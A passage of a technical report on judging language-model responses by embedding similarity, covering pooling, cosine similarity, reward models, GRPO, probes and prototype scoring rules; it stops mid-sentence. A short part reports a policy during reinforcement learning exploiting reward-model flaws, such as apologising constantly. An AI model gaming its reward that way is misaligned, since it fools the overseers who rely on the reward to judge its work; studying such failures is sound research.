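# Judging Language Model Responses by the Similarity of Their Internal Embeddings

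## What it means to judge a response by its embedding

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the text it processes into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that it computes while predicting the next word. Texts with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and several groups of researchers have used this to judge a model's responses. They represent a whole response by one vector, called its embedding, measure how close it is to a reference they trust, and treat closeness as a sign of quality. The reference may be a set of responses that people liked, a known good answer, or the other responses that the same model gave to the same question.

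Training a chatbot on feedback requires scoring far more responses than people could mark by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. Judging by embeddings is mostly an attempt to replace the reward model or make it smaller. Two responses can be very similar even when one is right and the other wrong, so the method works only when similarity is a good guide to quality.

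### From text to a single vector

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. People preferred Response A to Response B. Response A describes mitochondria in one sentence as the cell's powerhouses, which generate energy through respiration. Response B is long and technical, and describes them as organelles that make proteins from messenger RNA.

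A language model first splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. One comes from attention, which mixes in information from other positions. The other comes from a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately:

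new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, which yields one number for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those numbers into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains this process in full. The model computes the hidden states whether or not anyone looks at them, and they are large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists 768 numbers per vector for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

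A forty-token response has forty hidden states at each layer, and a longer response has more. To compare two responses, we first reduce each one's hidden states to a single vector, which is called pooling. The two most common methods are keeping the last token's hidden state and averaging the hidden states of all tokens.

The argument for using the last token is that attention in chatbot-style models gives each position information only from the positions before it, so only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) gives this as the reason last-token pooling is the most common choice. The argument for averaging is that last-token pooling forces information from the whole text through one position. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a bound on how much an early token can influence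 the final vector, notes that this influence can fade quickly with depth, and reports that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as the input grows longer.

Experiments disagree on whether to use the last token's embedding or pool over many tokens. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, testing how well a probe (a small classifier on frozen hidden states) could detect 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone or toxicity. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a passage with the property above one without it. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, scored 0.780 and the last token scored 0.764, with wider gaps of 0.042 to 0.113 on properties of medium difficulty. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to train models on reasoning problems and found the reverse. With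 a 4-billion-parameter model, last-token pooling gave 82.3% accuracy and averaging gave 79.5%. The results probably differ because a worked solution ends with its answer, while tone is spread over a whole passage.

Other choices may matter more than pooling. Agarwal found that the method for turning pooled vectors into a direction changed results by about 0.15, compared with 0.016 for pooling. The choice of layer also matters. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some middle layer beat the final one on nearly every task in a standard set of embedding tests, with average gains of 2% to 16%. Two papers that use the phrase "the embedding of a response" may therefore be measuring rather different things, because the embedding depends on the model, the layer and the pooling rule.

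### Measuring closeness

The standard measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths.

In two dimensions, suppose a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The products of their components sum to 12 + 12 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the vector (6, 8), which is twice as long as a but points the same way, has a similarity to a of exactly 1. The similarity to a is 0 for (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to a, and −1 for (−3, −4), which points the opposite way.

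Some methods use straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. If every vector is scaled to length one, the two give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Without that scaling, the rankings can differ.

### How a standard reward model does it

The data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers collect preferences in this form because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

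To build the usual kind of reward model, developers take a language model, remove its output layer and attach a reward head. The head is a list of weights w, one for each entry of the response embedding h, and the score is their inner product:

r = w · h

The embedding here is normally the last token's hidden state at the top layer. Huo and colleagues report that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored response A at 1.23 and response B at −0.92 on the mitochondria example.

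The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a gap of 2.15, the formula gives A a 90% chance of being the preferred response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the human choice. That loss is about 0.11 if people chose A and would have been 2.26 if they had chosen B, so it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Lambert derives the loss step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, and stresses that only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.23 means little by itself.

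A standard reward model already judges a response by its embedding. Its linear head is a similarity rule, as the discussion of labelled examples will prove. The methods in this report differ from it mainly in how they get the point of comparison. They compute it directly from a few examples, a reference, or a group of samples, whereas a reward model learns it through long training that also changes the embeddings.

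An implicit reward model scores a response using the probabilities of its tokens rather than an embedding. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained language model to its probability under a reference model. Using token probabilities instead of embeddings affects how well the model's judgements generalise.

The usual measure for all of these is pairwise accuracy, which *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The measure doesn't show how far apart the two scores are or why one response ranked higher. Response A was both more accurate and more concise than response B, so a scorer that rewarded only brevity would have ranked that pair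 correctly.

### What the scores are for

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use of the scorer. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model. A larger N raises the expected score but requires more computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this trade-off.

The other use is training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the language model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that paper). GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. GRPO estimates the expected reward from the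 group average, so it doesn't need the second network of similar size that PPO, an older method, uses for that estimate.

If four responses earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97 produce the same advantages, even though they are much closer together. GRPO therefore magnifies tiny differences in similarity, which helps if they track quality and hurts if they are noise.

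High pairwise accuracy is also a better sign that a judge will work well for selecting responses than for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but can be a worse source of training rewards than a less accurate one.

### Four things to compare a response with

**Labelled examples.** The scorer compares a new response with stored past responses whose ratings are known. *RLNVR* (2025) does this for posts written by a system named Walter. It multiplies each past post's similarity to the new post by the past post's success, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and uses the largest product as the reward. A scorer can also condense the examples into prototypes. Huo and colleagues compute a centre for the embeddings under each label, such as harmful and harmless, and measure how far a new response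 lies from each centre. They do this to interpret existing reward models, but the distances could also serve as a score.

A **preference direction** is the average embedding of chosen responses minus the average embedding of rejected ones, a vector that points from worse to better. A response scores well if its embedding lies far along this direction. Agarwal uses the same subtraction to build directions for tone and other properties. *Legend* (2024) also takes this approach, using a model's representations to annotate how much safer one response in a pair is than the other, then training an ordinary reward model on the annotated pairs.

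If someone has already written a good answer, the scorer can measure a response's similarity to that **reference answer**. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives zero reward when the cosine similarity s is at or below a threshold τ, and a reward of (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. With τ at 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.75. This approach is appealing because a faithful paraphrase can score as high as a word-for-word match. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea for images, in which a reinforcement learning agent's reward is the cosine similarity between an embedding of its current view and an embedding of a goal written in words.

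A response's embedding can be compared with those of other samples for the same prompt, which requires neither labels nor a reference. Zhang and colleagues take the last-token hidden states of a group of responses, scale them to length one and find a consensus centroid, a centre that gives outliers little weight. The closer a response is to this centroid, the higher its reward. The method relies on correct solutions ending up in the same region while wrong ones scatter, which is plausible for arithmetic but much less so for a question that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

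The vectors sometimes come from a separate model rather than the one being judged. *RLNVR* uses a small encoder with 384-dimensional output, and the work on semantic rewards also uses a sentence-embedding model. Developers train such encoders to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A chatbot is trained to predict the next token, so any similarity between its hidden states for good responses is a by-product.

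### Why anyone would want this

The most straightforward reason to judge responses by their embeddings is that it takes less computation. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small scorers on stored embeddings and compared them with full reward models. These scorers are not similarity rules, but they save computation in the same way, by reusing embeddings. With 10,000 training samples and 4,000 for evaluation, a scorer built from decision trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a neural network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters took 28 seconds. A reward model built on GPT-2 took 879 seconds on a graphics card, and one built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma took 4,755 seconds.

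Embeddings from the model that wrote the response require no extra computation, since the model produced them while generating it. A separate encoder has to process the text again.

The small scorers matched the full reward models on harmlessness data. On helpfulness data they fell behind the Gemma-based reward model, which improved more as labels became cleaner and more plentiful. When labels were few or noisy, which is when people tend to use small scorers, they did as well or better.

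Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a set of grade-school maths problems. One pass through the set took 658 minutes with rewards from embeddings, 1,412 minutes with GPT-4o as the judge, and 651 minutes with a simple rule that checked the final answer. Embeddings were therefore faster than GPT-4o but not faster than the rule, and the size of the gain over GPT-4o depends on the simulated rate of two judge queries per second.

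The remaining attraction is that similarity is a matter of degree. A right-or-wrong check gives every failed attempt a zero, so if every response in a GRPO group fails, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Embeddings almost always differ a little, so a similarity score still ranks the failures, though it may not rank them sensibly.

### A family of methods, and a confusing word

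Judging by embeddings covers several methods. Those above all score a response by its position in a vector space, but they differ in almost everything else, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. Some related methods are hard to classify. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) averages a model's internal activations over a few labelled comparisons, which resembles building a prototype, but then applies the average to the model's own computation and reads the score from token probabilities.

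Researchers often call these internal vectors "latent", a word also used in work on a different idea. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from reward models that write out an evaluation before giving a verdict. Its system, LatentGRM, replaces the written evaluation with a sequence of vectors about nine times shorter and then names the better response. These vectors carry intermediate reasoning, and the system does not score a response by how close its embedding is to another embedding. At 8 billion parameters, with a majority vote over five runs, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests of preference judgement, compared with 68.1% for a matching judge that wrote out its reasoning.

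## Whether hidden states separate preferred from rejected responses

Judging responses by their embeddings only works if good and bad responses end up in different places. Researchers often describe this as hidden states "encoding" preferences, which can mean three claims of very different strength:

- The information is present in the hidden states. This is almost always true and means little, because hidden states retain most of the text, and a large enough network could recover the text and judge it from scratch.
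- A small trained probe can read the information. Someone has to supply labelled responses, from which the probe learns which directions in the vector space matter.
- Plain similarity reveals the information. Without any training, good responses are closer to other good responses than bad ones are.

Most of the evidence is about probes, which can succeed where a scorer that uses cosine similarity to a liked example fails. Suppose an embedding has three entries. The first two track a response's subject and wording, and the third tracks its quality. A liked example is (10, 0, 1). A good new response that takes a different approach is (8, 6, 1), and a bad one that imitates the liked example is (10, 1, −1). The good response's cosine similarity to the liked example is 0.80 and the bad one's is 0.98, so the bad response scores higher. A probe that had learned to use only the third entry would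 score the good one higher. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and quality is probably a small part of what makes two texts differ.

### A direct test of similarity

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses drawn at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. They ran each response, together with its prompt, through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, they averaged the token vectors into one embedding per response and computed the cosine similarity for all 19,900 pairs of embeddings. Responses with the same label were more similar on average than responses with different labels, and the gap grew with depth. Huang and colleagues conclude that deep hidden states "effectively capture human preferences".

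The test supports something weaker. Scale every embedding to length one, and let c be the average of the chosen embeddings and r the average of the rejected ones. Leaving aside a small correction for comparing a response with itself, the gap is

average similarity within labels − average similarity across labels = ½|c − r|²

The gap measures the distance between the centres of the two groups but does not measure how much the groups overlap. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped spreads and, along the line joining their centres, chosen responses lie on average a quarter of a standard deviation further out than rejected ones. A random chosen response would then lie further out than a random rejected one only 57% of the time, yet with enough samples the gap between the centres would be unmistakable.

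Nearly all the test's comparisons are also between answers to different questions, because Huang and colleagues sampled the chosen and rejected responses separately. The embeddings average over the prompt's tokens as well as the response's. Best-of-N selection and GRPO have to rank several answers to the same question, and an average gap across mixed prompts doesn't show that similarity can do that. A more relevant test would compare the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair and count how often the chosen one is closer to the centre of other chosen responses.

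The same paper also reports scores from a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for both responses in 300 of the comparisons at layer 30. Greater similarity between two responses correlated strongly with a smaller absolute difference between their scores. Almost any sensible scorer would show this pattern, since near-identical texts should get near-identical scores. The absolute difference also doesn't show which response is better.

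A result in the paper's appendix is closer to what a scorer needs. Huang and colleagues took responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and, for each prompt, sorted them by hand into eight that exploited flaws in the reward model and eight normal ones. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two kinds. Because these responses share a prompt, plain similarity picks up a real difference between them, but an obvious one. In the paper's example, the reward model had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the policy apologised constantly. Spotting that is much easier than telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

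### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues used these observations to motivate a system called R2M. It addresses reward over-optimisation, which gets worse as the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's current hidden states. It still scores responses with the usual reward head rather than by cosine similarity.

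The policy writes a response, and R2M stores its last-layer hidden state for every token. The reward model reads the same text and produces its usual last-token embedding, H. A cross-attention module then compares H with each of the policy's hidden states, gives more weight to those that match, and adds them up to form a second embedding, Ĥ. The reward head scores a mixture of the two:

final embedding = ω H + (1 − ω) Ĥ

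The weight ω starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to a floor of 0.6 when the policy is Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.7 when it is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It reaches this floor before the halfway point of training. Because both floors are above 0.5, the reward model's own embedding always has the larger weight.

After each policy update, R2M retrains the cross-attention module and the reward head and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. This needs no new human labels because, in each group of responses to a prompt, R2M treats the response with the highest current score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss, with an extra term that discourages evenly spread scores within a group.

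R2M produced sizeable gains in the main experiments, which add it to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. On this benchmark, R2M raised Llama's win rate from 30.2% to 38.2%, or from 28.4% to 34.5% after a correction for length, and Qwen's win rate from 26.0% to 31.2%. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the original summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

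Most of the gain seems to depend on the policy's hidden states, though some could come from simply updating the reward model. Updating only the reward head, without the hidden states, gave Llama a win rate of 31.8%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance gave 26.4%, worse than plain RLOO.

In a control more relevant to similarity methods, Huang and colleagues fed in the real hidden states but left the cross-attention module untrained. The win rate was 27.4%, about the same as with noise. The reward model's pairwise accuracy on UltraFeedback showed the same pattern for the Llama policy. It was 72.3% without the policy's hidden states, 69.2% with them but no training, and 78.6% after training. This isn't quite a test of plain similarity, because an untrained attention module scrambles vectors in a way that cosine similarity does not. It does show that hidden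 states can be useless to an untrained module even when they help a trained one a great deal.

### What a small probe can read

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of conversations that are identical except for the final reply, with a label for the reply a person preferred. It can therefore be used to test whether hidden states distinguish two answers to the same prompt. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, used it to study Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation to get an embedding, then trained a linear probe on the difference between the two embeddings in each of 32,000 pairs.

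On 8,000 other pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.5% to 62.6%). A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a regression on differences in reply length and vector size reached 52.9%. So the hidden states contain a little information about preference beyond length.

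These numbers come from the third version of the paper, published in November 2026. The first version reported 95.2% for a larger nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but Kirin has withdrawn both figures. The evaluator's test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. Swapping the order cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%, and averaging over both orders gives 64.7%.

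The linear probe's result came from leakage. Each pair appeared in the data twice, once as a difference and once with the sign flipped, and for many pairs a random split put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. The second version fixed this but introduced an error that lowered the measured accuracy. It shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the replies are. This made the two conversations identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the evaluation counted all 615 as mistakes.

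Anyone testing a similarity scorer could repeat the last two errors. Building a prototype from responses whose partners appear in the test set causes the same kind of leakage, and truncating long inputs can delete the text the scorer should compare.

Kirin also withdrew the first version's evidence that models represent preference as a comparison between two replies, rather than as a property of each. A linear probe can't settle this, because

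w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

For a linear scorer, scoring the difference between two embeddings is the same as scoring each one and subtracting. A nonlinear network that saw both replies together reached 65.6%, which is 0.7 points above the network that scored them separately, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.4. This suggests that similarity scorers may not lose much by scoring one response at a time, as they normally do.

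One small model and one dataset are limited evidence, but a much larger study also finds that human preferences in HH-RLHF are hard to predict from hidden states. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) gave 50 open-weight models two answers in one prompt and asked which was better, then trained probes on the hidden states just before each model gave its verdict. The table shows average agreement with the human label. It also includes a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths, and the models' own verdicts averaged over both answer orders.

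| Benchmark | Length only (%) | Model's verdict (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU safety data | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

On HH-RLHF, the probes did slightly worse than the verdicts. Kirin's probe did better than these probes, perhaps because it was trained on so many pairs. The probes reached high accuracy mainly where length alone predicts the label, which suggests that much of the signal they use is superficial.

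Hidden states still separate some preferred responses from rejected ones after surface features are accounted for. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested probes on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which contains pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. When they removed the influence of length, position, formatting and several other surface features, probe accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, while probes trained on shuffled labels got 50.7%. A little over half of the advantage over chance remained. A method that relies on plain similarity has no such correction unless someone adds it, and cosine similarity between raw embeddings probably reflects length and formatting too.

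A successful probe also doesn't show that the model used the information when it produced its own verdict, a question Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open. This hardly matters for scoring responses, because the signal can be useful whether or not the model uses it.

### Correct answers are easier to recognise than preferred ones

Results on mathematics look much stronger. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They averaged the hidden states over each solution, reduced the averages to 50 dimensions and trained a linear classifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer.

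That 80% isn't directly comparable with the 61.5% for preferences. The classifier judged single solutions to different problems, so it could do well just by recognising hard problems, which the model usually gets wrong. The flat curve across layers makes this more plausible, because the earliest layers have done little processing. They mostly reflect which words are in the text and are unlikely to show whether an argument is valid.

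The paper's main experiment is more convincing because it compares solutions to the same problem, where difficulty can't help. Guo and colleagues built a small reward model, first released in May 2025 as ELHSR and later renamed SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t. From this vector it computes a reward r_t with one linear function and a weight g_t between 0 and 1 with another. The score of the whole response is the weighted average:

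R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

Because r_t is linear in h_t, the score equals a standard linear reward head applied to a weighted average of the hidden states. SWIFT learns the averaging weights and keeps the language model frozen. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 270,000 parameters. With 16 samples from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, removing the learned weights lowered accuracy on MATH from 54.6% to 50.2%.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2% of the test problems with a single attempt and 62.6% when SWIFT chose among 64 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model reached 53.4% on the same task. SWIFT had the advantage of training on Llama's own solutions to similar problems, but so did a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter reward model Eurus, which reached only 50.2%. So hidden states seem to contain information about correctness that a small linear model can use.

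This is still evidence that a model trained to read hidden states can separate preferred from rejected responses. Latent-GRPO, the method in *Silence the Judge*, relies on the further assumption that correct solutions cluster without any training.

There are several reasons to expect correctness to be easier to predict from hidden states than preference. One is that the labels are cleaner. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, whereas people disagree about which of two replies is better, and a probe can't predict their disagreements. Suppose, for illustration, that the HH-RLHF label matched the typical reader's preference in 75% of pairs, with errors at random. A probe that agreed with the typical reader 73% of the time would then score only 61.5%, so this much label noise could make a fairly good probe look weak.

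The hidden states also come from different models. SWIFT uses the states of the model that wrote the solution, which may reflect how certain that model was at each step. Kirin's model processed replies written by other systems, so its hidden states don't record how certain those systems were.

People's preferences also depend on several traits, including accuracy, length, tone and caution, and the right amount of each varies with the prompt. For example, a refusal is a good reply to a request for help with a crime but a bad reply to a request for a recipe. A single direction in the vector space, or a single cluster of preferred responses, can't easily represent a trait that is good for some prompts and bad for others.

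Written verdicts show the same contrast. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 42 language models with human scores on two benchmarks covering eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

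### Asking the model for a judgement first

Most of the embeddings so far have come from a model that was only writing or reading a response. Another approach is to add an instruction such as "rate this response" and use the hidden states that follow. The embedding then reflects the model's computation as it prepares a rating, which may make quality more prominent. This requires an extra pass through a model, which reduces the computational saving, though the model can be small.

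Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether small models' hidden states can be used to predict a much larger model's ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer maths and science questions, and had DeepSeek-V3 score each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including logic, fluency and factual accuracy. They then gave the same rating instructions to four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on those models' hidden states to predict DeepSeek's scores, typically with fewer than 100 examples per score level.

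The classifiers separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 80% to 90%. When they predicted the exact score out of five, their F1 score was 50% to 60%. On most tasks, using the classifiers was over 20 points better than asking the same small models for a score. A model with 1 billion parameters sometimes beat one with 8 billion.

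Li and colleagues take this as evidence that judging a text needs much less capacity than writing one. The results fit that idea, but the classifiers were predicting scores from another model, DeepSeek, and those scores are probably more consistent than people's preferences. The classifiers are good enough for rough filtering. When the researchers used them to choose training data for a different model, the results were comparable to using data selected by DeepSeek.

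A language model that rates responses from 1 to 10 gives most of them scores near the top, which produces many ties, and it often gives a different score when asked again. To address these problems, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tried linear probes on the hidden state where the rating would appear. Qwen3 14B picked the preferred response 74% of the time with written scores and 78% with a probe, averaged over ten benchmarks of preference pairs. For Phi-4, the figures were 74% and up to 80%.

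A method that needs no training did equally well on Phi-4. It averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, and reached 80%. With Qwen3 14B, it reached only 64%. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful when a model's output probabilities are badly calibrated.

The probes were also trained without preference labels, by treating stronger models' responses as good and weaker models' responses as bad. Their average accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of probes trained on labelled pairs. This method makes labels easy to obtain, but the probes may partly learn to recognise the style of strong models.

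Girrbach and colleagues' result on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs labeled by objective correctness, is hard to reconcile with the table above. They report 88% to 90% accuracy for probes on Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged 54.8%. Girrbach and colleagues showed the model one response at a time and trained their probes on other data, while Mukherjee and Sitaram showed both responses and trained on part of JudgeBench itself. These differences don't obviously explain a gap of more than 30 points. Until someone explains it, neither figure can be relied on as a measure of how well probes detect correctness on hard questions.

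### Which layer to read

The best layer varies between studies, but it usually lies between the middle and the top. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that middle-to-upper layers often match human scores better than the final layer does. Their method, LAGER, converts the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the possible scores, combines the layers and computes the average score. On three benchmarks, it improved the correlation with reference scores by up to 7.5% over the best alternative, without changing the model. The small models that Li and colleagues studied also had their strongest signals in the middle-to-upper layers.

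Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in reading an earlier layer instead of the final one when models scored one answer at a time on two benchmarks in Indian languages. They chose the best layer on part of the data and tested it on the rest. It beat the final layer for 52% of the models on one benchmark and 50% on the other, about what chance would produce. They suggest that reading an earlier layer helps only when the error arises at the output stage, as it does when an answer's length biases the model's score.

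They also found that hidden states can contain information about a model's verdict well before a simple read-out can recover it. Replacing the hidden states at one layer with those from another run could change the verdict starting about 58% of the way through the network, but converting the hidden states directly into a verdict only gave the model's final answer at about 91%. A similarity rule applied between those points might also miss information that later layers can already use.

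In the R2M similarity test, the gap was largest at layer 30 of 32, the deepest layer tested, though the system uses the last layer. In Kirin's study, the final pass through the layers gave 61.5%, and adding the three earlier passes gave 60.6%. SWIFT's results barely depended on how many layers it read. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 74.5% over three maths datasets when reading four layers and 74.6% when reading all layers.

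A trained reader like SWIFT can learn to ignore unhelpful layers, so a poor choice of layers affects it little. Plain similarity can't do this, so its results depend on the chosen layer. A sensible way to choose is to compare a few layers, from the middle upwards, on labelled pairs of responses to the same prompt. This uses preference labels, so a similarity method tuned this way isn't really label-free.

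## Scoring by similarity to labelled examples

The cosine similarity between two responses does not show which one is better, because it is symmetric. Response A is exactly as similar to response B as B is to A, but if A is better than B, then B is worse than A.

Suppose a scorer used some function f to turn similarity into the probability that people prefer A to B. Swapping the responses leaves their similarity unchanged, so f gives the same probability that people prefer B to A. The two probabilities must add up to one, so each must be one half, whatever f is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, state that for a comparison to be usable, the vector representing a pair of responses must change sign when the responses swap places. Unlike cosine similarity, the difference between the two embeddings, h_A − h_B, has this property.

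A scorer can avoid the problem by comparing each response with a common reference. If s(A) and s(B) measure how close the responses are to that reference, then s(A) − s(B) changes sign when A and B swap places. The reference can be a set of responses that people have labelled as chosen or rejected.

### Prototypes and votes

The simplest rule averages the embeddings of the chosen responses into a prototype, p₊, and scores a new response by its similarity to that prototype:

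s = cos(h, p₊)

This rewards a response for being typical of chosen responses. But chosen and rejected responses have a lot in common, such as their language, their format and often their topics, so a response can be close to the chosen prototype and even closer to the rejected one. The two-prototype rule corrects for this by averaging the rejected responses into a second prototype, p₋, and subtracting:

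s = cos(h, p₊) − cos(h, p₋)

The two rules can give different results. Suppose embeddings have two entries, the chosen prototype is (1, 0) and the rejected prototype is (0.6, 0.8). Response A is (0.8, 0.6) and response B is (0.6, −0.8). All four vectors have length one, so each cosine similarity is an inner product.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to chosen prototype | 0.80 | 0.60 |
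| Similarity to rejected prototype | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Difference | −0.16 | 0.88 |

A scores higher than B on similarity to the chosen prototype alone, 0.8 to 0.6. But A is also very close to the rejected prototype, so B scores higher, 0.88 to −0.16, when the scorer subtracts each response's similarity to that prototype.

The logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability, with a temperature T that controls how confident the scorer is:

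P(B preferred to A) = σ((s(B) − s(A)) / T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the two-prototype rule's gap of 1.04 gives B an 89% chance of being the preferred response, while the chosen-prototype rule gives A a 60% chance.

The scorer needs a temperature, T, because cosine similarity has a limited range. With one prototype, two scores can differ by at most 2, so at a temperature of 1 the probability that one response beats the other can't exceed 88%. Real gaps are usually much smaller. For similarities of 0.98 and 0.97, a temperature of 1 gives a probability barely above 50%, while a temperature of 0.005 gives 88%. Developers can choose T by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on some labelled pairs. The choice doesn't affect which response scores higher. It doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor.

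A scorer can compare a new response with each labelled example separately instead of averaging the examples. Each example gets more weight the closer it is to the response. For instance, the weight of example i might be e^(cos(h, hᵢ)/T). The score is the chosen examples' share of the total weight. With one chosen and one rejected example, this share equals σ((cos(h, p₊) − cos(h, p₋))/T), so it ranks responses in the same order as the two-prototype rule.

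With more examples, a vote can give high scores to several separate kinds of good response, which an average can't. Suppose people like a very short answer at (0.6, 0.8) and a very thorough one at (0.6, −0.8), but dislike a middling one at (1, 0). The average of the two liked answers is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as the disliked one, so the two-prototype rule gives every response a score of zero. In a vote at a temperature of 0.1, a copy of either liked answer scores 98% and a copy of the disliked one scores 4%.

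Voting requires storing every example and comparing each new response with all of them. At low temperatures, the nearest few examples decide the outcome, so a single wrong label can affect the result more than it would in an average. The rule in *RLNVR*, which rewards a post according to one past post that is both similar and successful, has the same weakness.

### Why a prototype rule is a linear reward head

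The two-prototype rule looks quite different from a standard reward head, but if the embeddings and prototypes all have length one, it is one:

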